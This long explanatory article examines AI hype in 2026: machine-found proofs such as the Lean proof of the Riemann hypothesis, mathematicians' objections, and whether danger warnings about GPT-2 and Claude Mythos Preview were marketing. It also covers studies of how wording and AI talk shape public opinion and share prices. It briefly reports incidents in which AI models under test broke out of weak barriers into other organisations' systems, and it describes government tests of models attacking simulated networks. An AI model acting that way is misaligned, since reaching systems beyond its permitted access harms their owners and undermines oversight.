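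The Riemann hypothesis was simpler to judge. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function is zero only where the real part of s is 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced.

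On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean. No person could read it all, but the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, using definitions that people had checked long before in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. So there was little room for the proof to be of an easier problem by mistake. The result was plainly new, since the hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026) reports that the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib declared full confidence in the result within a day. It adds that explaining the argument is a separate task. A version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, about as long as a shelf of textbooks, which a person could conceivably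 study.

### How much a solution matters

Mathematicians were complaining about AI announcements before the biggest ones arrived. On 2 June 2026 a working group published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. In a passage headed "Don't believe the hype", its signatories warn governments that technology companies have "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate what their products can do, and advise them to consult experts instead of press releases.

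The signatories object to companies announcing results in blog posts before anyone can evaluate them. Jim Portegies, who convened the group, told Scientific American that Google DeepMind took more than a year to publish the methods behind AlphaProof, the system it announced in 2024 for solving competition problems. The signatories also object to reports that play down the human work on which a result depends, and to treating particular mathematical tasks as a measure of a commercial product's general reasoning. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026), one of the signatories, also blames journalists for repeating the companies' publicity uncritically.

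News coverage then exaggerated the declaration. Futurism described it as throwing cold water on claims of a revolution in mathematics, but the text allows that AI "may already have initiated a significant chapter" in the subject's history.

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a second declaration, which is reproduced in Tao (2026), *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems but argue that solving them is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. For generations, nobody could solve a famous problem without a new idea, so a solution was good evidence of one. Companies benefit from that association when they announce that a model has solved a famous problem, but it may not hold for a machine that can try thousands of approaches and carry out enormous calculations.

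Cohn (2026) writes in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that current models are much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions. He describes their proofs as often cryptic, messy and full of unnecessary calculation, and compares them with Shinichi Mochizuki's long-disputed proof of the abc conjecture. Even if that proof is valid, it has had little influence, because hardly anyone else can follow it.

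AI systems may still have new ideas. *What the Machine Invented* sorts the October results by method, and classes the technique behind one result in algebra as new and others as combinations of known techniques. Human papers would divide in much the same way. Its judgements are one early assessment of a very large number of results.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well" in a reply published in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that understanding is the goal, but notes that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as a proof, and already accept some proofs that no single person can fully absorb. If many mathematicians are needed to interpret a machine's proof, he thinks that may be a good thing. He works for one of the companies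 concerned, but his argument is fair, and the shorter version of the Riemann proof supports it a little. The underlying disagreement is about who will interpret the proofs, and whether they will get any credit or pay for it.

The Association for Human Mathematics, a group that formed in September, called the October release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, in a statement on its website (AHM, 2026). OpenAI's own wording was becoming more modest. A year after the Erdős post, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the announcement that included Yang–Mills, described the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that experts would have to turn into understanding, which is a much better description than "solved".

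Terence Tao signed the medallists' declaration only months after appearing in a promotional video for OpenAI. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao now calls the video "that infamous advertisement". He objects to the companies' priorities and doesn't suggest that the models were worse than advertised.

The Leiden Declaration's advice to ask experts has held up well, because experts found the weak theorem, the missing credit and the 38 mismatched files. But a minister who read "Don't believe the hype" in June and concluded that AI could not do serious mathematics would have been wrong by September at the latest.

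## Whether warnings of danger are a form of advertising

A warning can advertise a product as effectively as a promise. A company that tells the public its model could break into a bank's computers also tells the bank that the model is unusually good at computer security. Some critics conclude that the AI industry's talk of danger is marketing, and that journalists who repeat it give the companies free publicity. This claim can be tested on two models that their makers held back as too risky, GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

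### The case against the warnings

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. He meant criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology but calls the technology bad instead of good. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* repeats an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. In it, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, tells investors that the company is amazingly good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta can control minds has accepted this sales pitch without checking whether the advertisements work that well.

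Vinsel used the word mainly to criticise academics and journalists, but its meaning has since widened. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the campaign group Pull the Plug, applies it to companies that exaggerate their own faults to show off their power. This is a different charge, because a journalist who overstates a danger may have believed what a company said, whereas a company that exaggerates its own faults knows more than its audience and profits from the audience's mistake.

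Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, one of the two linguists behind the octopus argument, make the fullest case against the companies in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (MIT Technology Review, September 2026). They review several months of alarming news, including security incidents in which AI models under test got into other organisations' systems. They argue that the companies chose humanlike language to make their software seem like the beginnings of AGI, and that reporters repeated it. In their view, a phrase like "rogue model" also shifts blame onto the model and away from the company whose engineers ran a program that could attack computers, with only weak barriers to contain it.

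The point about blame is good, and it holds even if every warning is true. Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, similarly complains that the industry attributes whatever a model does to the model's intentions. But Gebru and Bender also treat poor security as the real explanation for the incidents. Poor security doesn't rule out a capable model, since a weak program would not have got past even weak barriers. Their doubts about that summer's mathematical results look weaker now, because the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came two months later.

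Critics also suspect that companies issue warnings to shape the law. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, an interview with Goodman (2026), Gebru called their appeals "a ploy for regulatory capture" and contrasted them with liability under existing laws. Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. A licensing system, for instance, might cost a large laboratory very little but keep a small rival out of the market. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) adds that the makers present themselves as the only people who can protect everyone from what they are making. In *The Other AIs*, Houser (2026) thinks the awe these warnings inspire helps companies raise money, though she is glad that the latest alarm has more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation.

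Most industries, including airlines, don't advertise the dangers of their products. Critics who say AI companies do this are relying on dangers that also prove ability. Hacking fits their argument because the skill that lets a model attack a network also lets it help the network's owner find security flaws. A model that invents references or ignores instructions is just a worse product, so a company gains little by admitting these faults. Warnings that people could lose control of AI fall in between, since they imply great power but also a product that doesn't do what its owner wants.

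The charge that warnings are advertising can also become impossible to refute. If a company is hyping its model whether it calls the model safe or dangerous, it can avoid the charge only by saying nothing, and it might then be hiding a hazard. The charge therefore has to be tested case by case.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion adjustable values, trained on eight million web pages. It published samples of the model's writing but released only a much smaller version, with 124 million. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam or abusive posts. It described the decision as an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". Many people remember the phrase in the Guardian's headline, which said the system might be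 "too dangerous to release".

OpenAI then released the model in stages, so that researchers could study each version before the next one came out. It published a version with 355 million values in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November. By then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, wrote that their monitoring of public forums had found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse. When researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible the models' writing was, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the August version 6.72, so the last three months of delay withheld only a small improvement in credibility.

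In August, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2 model, two graduate students built their own copy with roughly $50,000 worth of computing and put it online. No flood of fake news followed. OpenAI could argue that its delay limited misuse, which is possible, but more likely it foresaw the right misuses and overestimated how useful GPT-2 would be for them. Spammers and propagandists did take up language models later, when the models were much better and easier to use.

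When OpenAI warned about GPT-2 in February 2019, it was a non-profit with nothing to sell. It set up a profit-making arm the following month and received a billion dollars from Microsoft in July, and the publicity may have helped. However, a company that only wanted publicity had little reason to spend nine months studying the risk and then report that it hadn't materialised. The warning was probably sincere, though wrong about how soon the harm would come. It also made GPT-2 much more famous than a list of its test scores would have.

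### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the general public. It gave the model to selected companies and open-source projects so that they could fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. This programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

The claims were about finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and an attacker needs to do both. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, such as a place where too much input overwrites the computer's memory. Developing an exploit means working out exactly what input would use the flaw to, say, take control of the machine. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview showed "a leap" in these skills and had found thousands more serious flaws. According to Techdirt's *AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), Anthropic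 also reported that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

Security experts disagreed at once about the Mythos announcement. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier called it a marketing stunt. A sceptic quoted by Marcus in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* thought it "smells overhyped", chiefly because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and Anthropic hadn't made clear how much people had helped it. This was a reasonable complaint in April. Restricting a model protects the public if the warning is true, but it also keeps outsiders from finding out if the warning is false, and it makes people want the model. *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human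 intervention* (Axios, 2026) reports that by May major companies and governments were clamouring for access.

### What the outside reviews found

In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model that sceptics said was just as good, was about three months ahead.

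The sceptics had some reason for doubt. Mythos Preview had two versions, and some early comparisons used the weaker one, which was close to GPT-5.5. Both models also scored near the maximum on several benchmarks, so the gap between them only appeared on harder tests.

Epoch AI found the evidence on *finding* flaws much less clear. The number of high-severity and critical flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Glasswing had also paid for an enormous amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The startup AISLE reported that small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, although recognising a flaw can be much easier than finding it in a large program.

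The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program and one of the most heavily checked in the world, gave the least flattering account. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found flaws better than earlier AI tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as good as elite security researchers. Both can be right, because a program that other AI tools have already searched has few flaws left to find. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'", and that the real gains in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

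### The flaws that nobody has fixed

The harshest criticism came in November from VulnCheck, a security firm that tracks software flaws. Its review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), used Anthropic's public ledger to show that only 217 of 37,966 findings were marked as fixed. Since early September, nearly 12,000 findings had been added, but only 15 fixes. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the review, called this "a staggering failure".

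The 37,966 findings are candidates that the model produced, and people had checked only about a sixth of them. The table lists the counts in order, using figures from VulnCheck and from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

| Stage, on 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws from the model | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside reviewers | 6,376 |
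| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Marked as disclosed to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

The 217 fixes are 0.6% of the candidates but about 4% of the flaws that maintainers had heard about. At the end of the month, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported a newer count of 629 confirmed patches, or 12%. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, checks VulnCheck's review against Anthropic's own figures and concludes that part of the criticism stands and part rests on a misreading. It adds that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly repaired in their own products.

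Reviewers confirmed 94% of the flaws they checked, but those may not have been typical of the rest. Anthropic began a service that sends reports to volunteer projects that sign up for it. By VulnCheck's count, curl had received 34 of these reports. It decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor vulnerabilities and had yet to judge nine. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that the company doesn't have enough people to check what its models find.

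These numbers are evidence mostly against Anthropic's promise that Glasswing would make important software safer. They do little to refute the warning, because several thousand real flaws that nobody has yet repaired are a reason to worry more about a model that writes exploits.

VulnCheck also argues that the danger can't be so great, because attackers have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. But defenders found those flaws first, with a model that attackers weren't supposed to have, so one would expect few attacks whether the danger was exaggerated or Glasswing was working.

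### The British government's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that sells no models, tested Mythos Preview. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve a year earlier. AISI also had the model attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

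The simulated network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside. At that point Mythos Preview had also failed on a second simulation, which modelled an industrial plant. Epoch AI notes that the stronger version later completed that one too, in three of ten attempts.

By December the institute had built a harder network, Zero Energy, with better security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help, which an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs. The test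 still had no active defenders, a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start, and OpenAI's safeguards were switched off. Even so, the result went well beyond April's.

So Anthropic's warning was largely accurate. Mythos Preview was a real advance in the more alarming of the two skills, and within eight months models from a rival company could do far more. Anthropic was less careful about the other skill, finding flaws, and credited the new model with gains that may have come largely from a bigger budget. The announcement was also superb publicity. Because a warning can be both accurate and good publicity, it is hard to judge one by the motives behind it.

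### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

Many warnings of danger come from people without a product to sell, which suggests that they are not only advertising. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away and urged organisations to act (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now'*). Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers.

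The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* remarks that the people most vocal about such risks have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along. That is fair about several of them, but it doesn't bear on whether they are right. They can also be a mixed group. The open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months, was signed by Stuart Russell, who had no model to sell, and by Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI the same year. Umbau's *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype* objects that the letter supported the fear of AI becoming too powerful by citing a paper on the harms of machine-written text by Bender, Gebru and others, who didn't share that fear.

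Vinsel's original point is the better answer. People with no product to sell can still repeat what a company told them, so many warnings may rest on a single press release. AISI's reports are stronger evidence than most because its staff ran the tests themselves.

The other reply is that heeding or publishing warnings can cost a company money. A laboratory that pauses training leaves expensive computers idle, and one that restricts a model gives up sales. A published warning can also help the other side in a lawsuit, since the company can't easily claim that a harm it described in a blog post was unforeseeable. Fear doesn't reliably please investors either. Salvaggio's essay links to a Reuters report from September in which Sam Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, amid fears about AI safety. The essay also mentions Jacob Coxon, a researcher who reportedly gave up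 his stake in Anthropic when he left to warn about the technology. Jones objects that Coxon offered no evidence for his prediction that AI might wipe out humanity, and giving up money shows only that he believed it.

These costs vary widely. Restricting a model to a group of large companies, which may become its best customers, costs a developer much less than not selling it at all.

### Telling an accurate warning from a promotional one

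A developer's motive to exaggerate makes its warning weaker evidence of danger, but doesn't make it evidence that the model is safe. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a listener gives a 20% chance to a model being dangerous, and thinks its maker would announce a danger 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. The odds of danger start at 1 to 4, and the announcement multiplies them by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the probability only to 27%. If an independent laboratory instead runs a test that a dangerous model would pass 90% of the time and a harmless one 5% of the time, a pass multiplies the original odds by 18 and raises the probability from 20% to 82%.

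The most useful evidence is whether the warning names an ability that outsiders can check, and whether the company lets them check it. Anthropic did well on this, though only after its announcement had spread worldwide. Outsiders can test whether a model can complete a 32-step attack, but they can't test in the same way a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. Jones attributes that figure to Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, and it might still be a sensible estimate.

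A warning is also more credible if it compares the model with others. If the danger comes from a general advance, an honest company will say that rival and older models can do some of the same things, even though this doesn't help sales. Anthropic's April claims would have been more informative with a test of how many of the same flaws its previous model could find for the same money.

A company's conduct is better evidence of its sincerity than its statements are. A company that believes its own warning should give investors the same account of the risk as the public, and accept binding rules that burden it at least as much as they burden its competitors. It should also say plainly which of its own decisions led to an incident. Gebru's demand that existing liability law apply to AI companies is a good test, because a firm that asks for new rules while seeking immunity under the old ones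 reveals a good deal about its priorities.

A company that checks its past warnings and reports when they did not come true gives people a reason to listen to the next one. OpenAI did this for GPT-2, and published findings that made its original fears look premature. Jones, who thinks AI could help people build biological weapons or attack power grids, argues that years of exaggerated alarms have left the public unable to tell which to believe.

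## What promotional claims do to public and investor expectations

Critics of AI hype mostly assume that it works. Researchers have tested this by comparing people's opinions after they read differently worded descriptions of the same system, and by tracking share prices after companies talk about AI. Wording alone has had little effect on readers' opinions, at least within an hour. Investors do pay more for companies that talk about AI, but the gain tends to vanish within about a year unless the company also actually develops or uses AI.

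### Humanlike wording

Much of the criticism concerns anthropomorphic language, wording that attributes human abilities or mental states to a machine. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested whether such wording makes people trust a product. They invented eight matched pairs of products, such as two drones or two legal advice programs, and wrote two short descriptions of each product. One described the software with words such as "know" or "decide", and the other avoided such words.

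The 954 participants chose between paired products, one described in humanlike terms and the other in plain terms. When asked which product they would trust for themselves, they chose the one with the humanlike description 2,544 times and the one with the plain description 2,441 times, a 51% to 49% split that chance could easily produce. The split was almost the same when they were asked which product would work better for its users in general.

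People did prefer humanlike descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants, and participants aged 61 to 65 preferred them across all the products. But Inie and colleagues ran so many comparisons that a few would have come out this way by chance. Participants' comments suggest that they were thinking mostly about what could go wrong. For example, one participant would rather trust AI to carry goods than passengers. One of the researchers was Emily Bender, a well-known critic of humanlike language for AI, so the team had no obvious reason to want the overall result.

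In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) took excerpts from three published articles about language models and three about recommendation systems, and edited each into two versions with the same content. One version said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands the mechanisms behind the models. Americans recruited online read seven or eight pages of one version. Before and after reading, they answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, whether safety tests work, and whether AI is good for society.

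Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results are if the wording has an effect with how probable they are if it has none. Among the readers who passed a comprehension test, and with both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was unclear on the other. The evidence was less decisive for language models alone. It favoured no effect on seven measures, was unclear on five, and weakly favoured an effect on one, which asked whether AI will match human teachers.

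A further 97 people read unedited excerpts that warned of catastrophe. Afterwards they took a much darker view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of 37). This comparison had no control group, and the questions about safety testing were different before and after reading, which may explain some of the drop in confidence. The change in their view of AI's effect on society is too large to explain that way. Their answers about losing control of AI did not clearly change, which is odd given what they had read.

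These results conflict less with the critics' worries if labels matter most to people who know nothing else about a system. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, gave each of 397 people one of ten names for a system and no description. "Artificial intelligence" sounded more humanlike than most of the other names, and more capable than "algorithm" or "machine learning", though no more capable than "computer program". But when people rated the system against a human at thirteen tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness, the name made no detectable difference. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with a person led people to treat every name as "not a human".

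In one experiment, 622 people read about a system that assigned maintenance work in a factory or graded staff in a call centre. They trusted the system more, and thought it fairer, when it was called an "algorithm" than when it was called "artificial intelligence". The "AI" label did make a system sound more capable than "algorithm" did. But a company that uses the label to win trust may be making a mistake.

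### An experiment that found an effect

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that a video can change people's beliefs about language models. The researchers showed 470 Americans either no video or one of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far such models have each of forty mental capacities, such as forming intentions or feeling tired. Those who had seen the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The gap remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers had drawn further conclusions of their own. A follow-up with 604 people nine months later gave similar results.

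The companion video changed the content as well as the vocabulary, by claiming that language models could be social partners with intentions. That probably explains why Chen and colleagues found an effect, while Hou and colleagues, who held the content constant, mostly did not. The effect was modest, and the companion video did not make people trust the models more. Trust was highest among people who had watched the tool video, at 4.77 out of 7, compared with 4.31 for the companion video.

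In the follow-up, people answered factual questions with the help of a fictitious assistant that sometimes contradicted itself. For example, it might confirm that divers can visit the sunken city of Port Royal, then mention that diving there is banned. People who had watched the machine video, which explained how a model generates text, were less likely to accept such answers.

Showing off real abilities doesn't automatically impress people. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, showed 270 Reddit users an AI assistant on a Reddit page, with either one function or three on display. People who saw three functions rated the assistant as more versatile, but not reliably as more intelligent or trustworthy.

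### What one reading session cannot show

All of these experiments measured opinions within minutes of a single exposure. Readers in 2026 had already seen years of headlines about machines that think and learn, so one more article, with or without those verbs, may change their opinions little even if the earlier headlines changed them a great deal. Testing the effect of those years of headlines would require a comparison group who had read only plain descriptions, and there are hardly any such people.

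Experiments could also miss small effects. Hou and colleagues compared 366 readers of humanlike texts with 352 readers of plain ones. On a yes-or-no question, the difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Asking people before and after reading makes an experiment more sensitive, but a one-point shift would probably still go undetected. Among the more than 250 million American adults, a shift of that size would amount to over 2.5 million people.

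The participants were also unusually careful readers, because the researchers paid them and dropped anyone who failed the comprehension test. Most people who hear about an AI result see a headline and perhaps a paragraph, so they are closer to Langer's participants, who had only a name to judge by.

The most important limit of Hou and colleagues' experiment is that its matched texts made the same claims in different words, while most hype misleads through its claims. A headline announcing that computers now read better than people would be just as wrong in plain language. Only the catastrophe texts varied in content, and people's views shifted a lot in that part of the experiment.

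### The subjects that reach the news

It matters who decides which claims reach the public. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen for the Reuters Institute at Oxford, examined 760 articles about AI in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of their sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

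Those figures measure who set the subject of the reporting, not its accuracy. A journalist can start from a press release and criticise its claims. The study also predates ChatGPT, and later news has included lawsuits, security incidents and job losses that no company would have chosen to publicise. Still, companies remain the first source for much of what the public hears about new models, since nobody else has them.

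### What Americans expect

Years of optimistic announcements have not made Americans enthusiastic about AI. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed them in June 2026, 9% said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, and 52% said it made them more concerned than excited. The figures a year earlier were 10% and 50%, which is no real change given the survey's margin of error of 1.8 points.

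*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% hold this view. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), the pollsters' own account, adds that eight in ten want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an October survey of more than 7,300 adults, which gave an overall sentiment score of 42 out of 100. Respondents expected AI to speed up economic growth but not to bring jobs.

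People seem to believe AI companies' claims about how powerful the technology is but doubt their claims about its benefits. These views are consistent, and the companies' warnings may have helped produce them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts his own company among those that have fallen short of their promises and considers this the most justified complaint against the industry.

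Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew, told Wiblin that the gap between the public and optimistic AI insiders was "night and day". *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) measured such a gap by asking American adults and Anthropic staff mostly the same questions. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the survey covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, all in August 2026.

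| Question | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 | 5% | over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |

The figures for work come from people with jobs, and those for time saved come from people who use AI at work. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, and disagreed mostly about the future and about how much time the tools save. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

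The staff may have high expectations because they believe their employer's publicity or own shares in the company. They also chose to work there, probably in part because they already expected rapid progress. They use the tools all day on work that suits the tools, such as programming, and some of them see models before anyone else does. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. It took place before that autumn's mathematical results, which make the staff's answer about discoveries look less extravagant.

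Even the public's fairly cautious view of what AI will do at work implies an economic boom. Sacher and colleagues fed each person's answers into an economic model, and the median result for the public was American growth of 5.4% in 2030, compared with 17.1% for the staff. Growth has usually been 2 to 3%. Few people would probably forecast 5.4% if asked directly, and the figure depends on Anthropic's model as well as on their answers.

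### Promises that raise their own funding

Promising that a technology will do something can make that outcome more likely. Sociologists who study expectations in science have examined this effect since the 1990s, and the Dutch scholar Harro van Lente called the process a promise–requirement cycle. If funders accept a researcher's promise, they put money behind it and start to treat the goal as something researchers are obliged to reach, and both the money and the pressure make success more likely. The standard example is Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chip companies planned their investments around the forecast, which helped keep it accurate for decades.

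Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory has a 10% chance of building a useful household robot with $10 million and a 40% chance with $1 billion. If it tells investors the chance is 40% and they provide the billion, the forecast becomes correct. If it says 90% and raises the same amount, the forecast is still far too high. A single success or failure would not show whether the forecast had been accurate.

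Bold forecasts can be partly defended on the grounds that they may attract the money needed to make them true, which helps to explain why investors gave AMI Labs a billion dollars before it had a product. This defence covers only statements about the future. A company that says its robot already folds laundry cannot make that true by raising money. Funding one company's promise may also leave a better idea without funding. Success stories rarely include this loss because nobody knows what the other projects would have achieved.

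### ".com", "AI" and the share price

Evidence that a label can raise a company's share price comes from the internet boom. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), by Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau, examined companies that changed to internet-style names, such as those ending in ".com", in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, the companies' shares gained about 74% more than expected. The gain did not depend on how much business a company did on the internet.

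"More than expected" has an exact meaning here. Economists first estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then subtract that from what happened. For day t, the abnormal return is

ARₜ = Rₜ − (α + βRₘₜ)

Here Rₜ is the share's return, Rₘₜ is the market's return, β is how strongly the share usually responds to the market, and α is the share's usual return on a day when the market doesn't move. For example, an invented company with α = 0 and β = 1.2 announces an AI plan on the first day.

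| Day | Share | Market | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | −1.0% | −0.5% | −0.6% | −0.4% |

The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the last column, 5.4%. For longer periods, researchers often compare the return from holding the share with the return on similar shares. If this company's share then falls 4% over nine months while similar shares rise 8%, its buy-and-hold abnormal return is −12 percentage points. Shareholders who sold in the first week gained from the announcement, but investors who bought then and kept the shares lost money.

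One company's abnormal return is weak evidence that an AI announcement moved its share price, because the company may have reported good profits on the same day. Averages over many companies are more reliable. This is one reason not to conclude much from the most dramatic recent case, the shoe company Allbirds, whose shares rose 600% after it turned to AI. *Allbirds’ 600% stock surge says a lot about how ‘AI washing’ became* (Dhanorkar, 2026) treats the rise as a sign that AI washing is the new greenwashing, the practice of exaggerating how good a business is for the environment.

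Investors in private companies have less public information than shareholders in listed ones. In 2019 MMC Ventures, a London investment firm, reviewed 2,830 European startups classed as AI companies and found no evidence in about 40% of them that AI was an important part of the business. It also reported that startups in the AI category attracted 15 to 50% more money in their funding rounds than other software companies. Outside databases had often applied the AI label, so the 40% figure doesn't mean that two in five founders were lying. Real AI companies may also need more money for computing and staff, so the label may not be what attracted the extra funding.

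### Talk and action

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, company executives began mentioning generative AI far more often when they discussed results with investors. *Corporate responses to generative AI* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that most of these mentions were positive and described something the company was doing. AI came up in 65% of earnings calls in one recent fourth quarter, according to The Daily Upside's *With AI Washing, C-Suite Lets Tech Take the Credit*. Michael Ni, an analyst quoted in the article, says chief executives have to tell investors "that they are not falling behind".

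The more executives talked about AI on a call, the larger the abnormal return over the three days around it, whether the price rose or fell, according to the asset manager Mirova's summary of a paper by Jia and colleagues. Executives also talked more about AI after their shares had made unusual moves, but that link disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between companies, such as how innovative they were. Cause and effect can easily run both ways in such data.

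*AI Washing*, by Boyuan Li, compares what American public companies said about AI with what they did from 2016 to 2024. Li used language models to measure "talk", a company's plans for its own AI investment as stated in its earnings calls, and "walk", the AI expertise of its workforce as shown in employees' CVs. When a company talked more about AI, it did not go on to employ more people with AI skills. Talk raised the share price around the call, but the gain reversed over the following months, whereas walk brought large and lasting gains.

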